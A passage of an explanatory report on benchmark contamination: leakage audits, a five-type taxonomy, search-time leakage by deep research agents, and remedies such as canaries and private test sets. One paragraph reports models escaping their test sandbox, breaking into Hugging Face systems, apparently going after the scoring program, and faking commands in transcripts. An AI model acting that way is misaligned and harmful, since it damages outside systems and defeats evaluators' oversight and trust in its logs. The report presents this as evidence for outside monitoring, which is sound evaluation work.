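Paraphrases and translations also spread, and phrase searches miss them. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) summarises audits that found leakage of 1% to 45% in popular question-answering tests, with leakage increasing over time. Angulo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on some tests after training on reworded test questions.

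Leaked questions don't always raise scores, however. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that models sometimes get them wrong. The study ranked models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and removing the 46% of questions that might have leaked hardly changed the ranking. But the models differed in size, so the gaps between their scores may have been too wide for leakage to reverse. Angulo and colleagues cite a controlled machine translation study in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion, and an effect that uneven could change a ranking.

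A stable ranking of models is weak evidence that a test still measures whether they use the retrieved passages, because the ranking can stay the same even if every model has learned the answers.

### Five routes and the safeguards they defeat

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, according to which safeguards fail to stop it:

| Type | What reaches the model | What can stop it | Safeguard that fails |
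|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct | The test question in any form, including a paraphrase | Keeping the questions private or removing them from training data | |
| 2. Derivative | The document behind the question | Checking where the document has appeared; asking questions that combine several sources | Keeping the questions private |
| 3. Temporal | A later event that settles the question | Asking about matters still open at the model's cutoff | Checking the source documents, which are older than the event |
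| 4. Distributional | Many other questions with the same pattern | Changing names, numbers or irrelevant details and comparing the scores | Writing new questions after the cutoff |
| 5. Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Blocking network access, cleaning the test environment and reading the logs | Every safeguard that concerns training data |

Their main claim is that keeping a test set private stops only direct contamination. EnronQA's questions, for example, were new, but the emails were already public, and hiding the questions would not have made the emails private.

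Keeping a test private is more effective when its documents are invented. If both the documents and the questions stay private, a model has no public source to learn from, and no later event can reveal the answers. The fourth and fifth types remain possible. GPT-4 Turbo's correct guesses about NeoQA's invented events may be an example of the fourth.

Acquired contamination has three levels. The answer may be in the test environment, for example in an old version of a file. The model may find it on the web, or it may break out of its environment to reach the answer.

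The evidence for the third level comes from one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI first said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. A later outside investigation found that they seemed to have focused more on how the scoring program worked. By both accounts, the models had also found a way to generate the answers themselves, which OpenAI says was possible from the test's published code. The investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, so an evaluator also needs monitoring from outside the environment.

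Few evaluators report any of this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders look for the five types in developers' reports on their models, papers that introduce tests, and third-party evaluations. None of the 38 documents covered all five types, and only 5% fully described a control for direct contamination. But the coders often disagreed. They agreed on how to code acquired contamination in 55% of the documents, and more than half of their disagreements about the rest were over whether the category applied at all. The types are useful as a checklist, but coders need clearer rules for when each one applies.

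### Finding the answer online during the test

Acquired contamination is a particular risk for deep research agents, which run many web searches before writing an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured it on six sets of medical questions, mainly with the open agent Tongyi Deep Research. They looked for three kinds of leak:

- Metadata leakage, where search results include a site that hosts test sets or exam questions.
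- Question leakage, where a page contains the question or its specific context but not the answer.
- Answer leakage, where a page contains both the question and the right answer.

They detected the first kind from web addresses, the second from long runs of matching text, and the third by having a DeepSeek model judge each page. On Medbullets, the model found 83% of the leaks that people had found and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, people confirmed about 95% of the leaks it flagged.

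The table gives the agent's scores with and without web search, and the share of questions for which it found a leaked answer. Wang and colleagues used only the longer half of the questions in MedMCQA and MMLU.

| Question set | Questions | Leaked answer found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72% | 87% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92% | 95% |
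| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73% | 76% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89% | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (subset) | 149 | 2.0% | 15% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28% | 41% |

Leaked answers clearly influenced the agent. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time just after. The 19% figure understates what the agent knew, because Wang and colleagues counted a missing provisional answer as wrong. Leaked metadata alone did not consistently help the agent.

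Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The figure appears to compare the full score of 24.8% with the 20.8% on the 77 questions that had no metadata leakage. This comparison is weak evidence because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions and got all three right. Even if it would have got them all wrong otherwise, the leaked answers added only 2 points to its score.

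The evidence from MedMCQA is stronger. Leaving out the 507 questions with leaked answers lowers the agent's score from about 87% to about 85%. Searching had raised its score by 15 points, so leaked answers probably account for only a small part of that gain.

Three other agents answered the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score. Step Deep Research's leakage rate was 9%. Valyu, which seems to search selected sources rather than the whole web, had a rate of 0% on MedQA but 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the research abstracts it searches.

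A retrieval test is contaminated if an agent finds the test's own answer key, but not if it finds a relevant article, because looking things up is part of the task. RepLiQA's questions and answers are on Hugging Face, so an agent with web access could download them even if its model's training ended in 2023. Giving the agent only the test's documents to search, with no internet connection, prevents this.

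### What each remedy stops and what it costs

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Training on the later parts before they come out | Training on any part once it is public | Researchers have to wait for text that already exists |
| Private set run by a third party | Public copies and web lookup | Exposure to the provider of a hosted model; public source documents | The operator's fees, and no outside checks |
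| Marker string | Training by developers who filter for it | Copies without the marker; developers who ignore it | Almost nothing |
| Provider terms | Training on the test requests | Feedback reports; breaches that nobody notices | Applying for approval or a special contract |
| New names or questions | Memory of the old answers | Familiar patterns; lookup once the new version is public | Generating and checking the new version |

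Releasing RepLiQA in parts provided fresh material for about a year. *Highlight & Summarize*, for example, used the April 2025 part. Staggered release only postpones exposure, however, and the last part has been public since June 2025.

A permanently private set can last longer, but the operator still has to send its questions to the developer's servers unless the model's weights can be downloaded and run on the operator's own machines. Privacy also prevents other people from finding mistakes. *Highlight & Summarize* could correct ten mislabelled items in the part of RepLiQA it used because that part was public.

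A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique sequence of characters that the test's creators put in every file. Developers can search for it and leave those files out of the training data. If a model can later complete the string, it has probably trained on at least one of the files. Failure to complete it is poor evidence that the model hasn't seen the test, because a model may not memorise a random string that it saw only a few times, and someone who copies a question into a forum will usually leave the marker behind. Canaries are still worth including because they take little effort to add.

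Provider terms depend on the service and the account. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement says that its Fable models keep data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with no retention for eligible customers. *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 profile on an independent website, reports that OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. The profile also says that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days and that customers can apply for zero retention.

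An evaluator can expose a test despite such terms. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data may include user feedback, bug reports and data that users have agreed to share. An evaluator who reports a wrong answer to the provider might therefore pass on the question, the document and the correction. No contract lets an outsider verify what happened to the data, but good terms make accidental training much less likely.

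Changing the test itself has the best evidence of effectiveness. When Liu and colleagues replaced the names in HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 could answer almost none of them without context, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 still got 13.5% right. They can replace the names again when models learn the new ones. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a similar method that rewrites the evidence in questions a model has memorised. One of its examples changes "Dubai" to "Mars", which a careful reader might reasonably reject.

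Writing new questions about the same documents is a weaker remedy, because a model that had trained on the documents could still know the facts. The new questions that Sharma and colleagues wrote for RepLiQA did make search harder. The share of questions on which all 12 retrieval systems found every gold document fell from 91% to 12%, probably in part because some of the new questions need several documents.

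Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the program that generates a test instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can then produce a fresh version and check how it was made. But a developer could also run the program thousands of times and train on the output, which would make the pattern familiar to the model even though every question in the next version was new.

### A dated record to publish with the score

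Because a text's exposure grows over time, each score should come with a record of what was known on the day of the test. The record should give the source of the text, its first known exposure, each model's training cutoff and score without the passages, and any filters used. The example below shows published details of RepLiQA's first test for one model beside a record that an evaluator could start today for another model.

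| Field | Test in May 2024 | Test in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | RepLiQA, first part: invented documents | RepLiQA, fifth part: invented documents |
| First known exposure | January 2024 for ten documents, late May 2024 for the rest | 9 June 2025, the date of public release |
| Model and stated cutoff | GPT-4o, October 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, 30 April 2026 |
| No-context score | 0.7% exact match, 8.6% word recall | Unknown until the evaluator runs it |
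| Filters | No-context score covers only questions with an answer in the document | To be stated before the test |

Some developers give two cutoffs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", both in January 2026. Where the two differ, the later one should be used to judge whether the model could have seen a text in training. The record should also name the exact version of the model, because a provider may change the model without changing its name.

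If the model can use tools, the evaluator should also record whether it had network access, who read the logs and whether anything outside the test environment monitored it. People can easily overstate these controls. Angulo and colleagues' own sample record lists acquired contamination as controlled because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. But nothing monitored the boundary from outside, so under their rules the entry should be "unknown".

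They allow "unknown" for every type of contamination and ask for a reason: nobody outside the developer could find out, the evaluator didn't check, or the information is confidential. For GPT-6 Astra and RepLiQA, whether the documents were in the training data is unknown because nobody outside the developer could find out. The no-context score is unknown only because the evaluator didn't check, and an evaluator can get it by running the questions without the documents.
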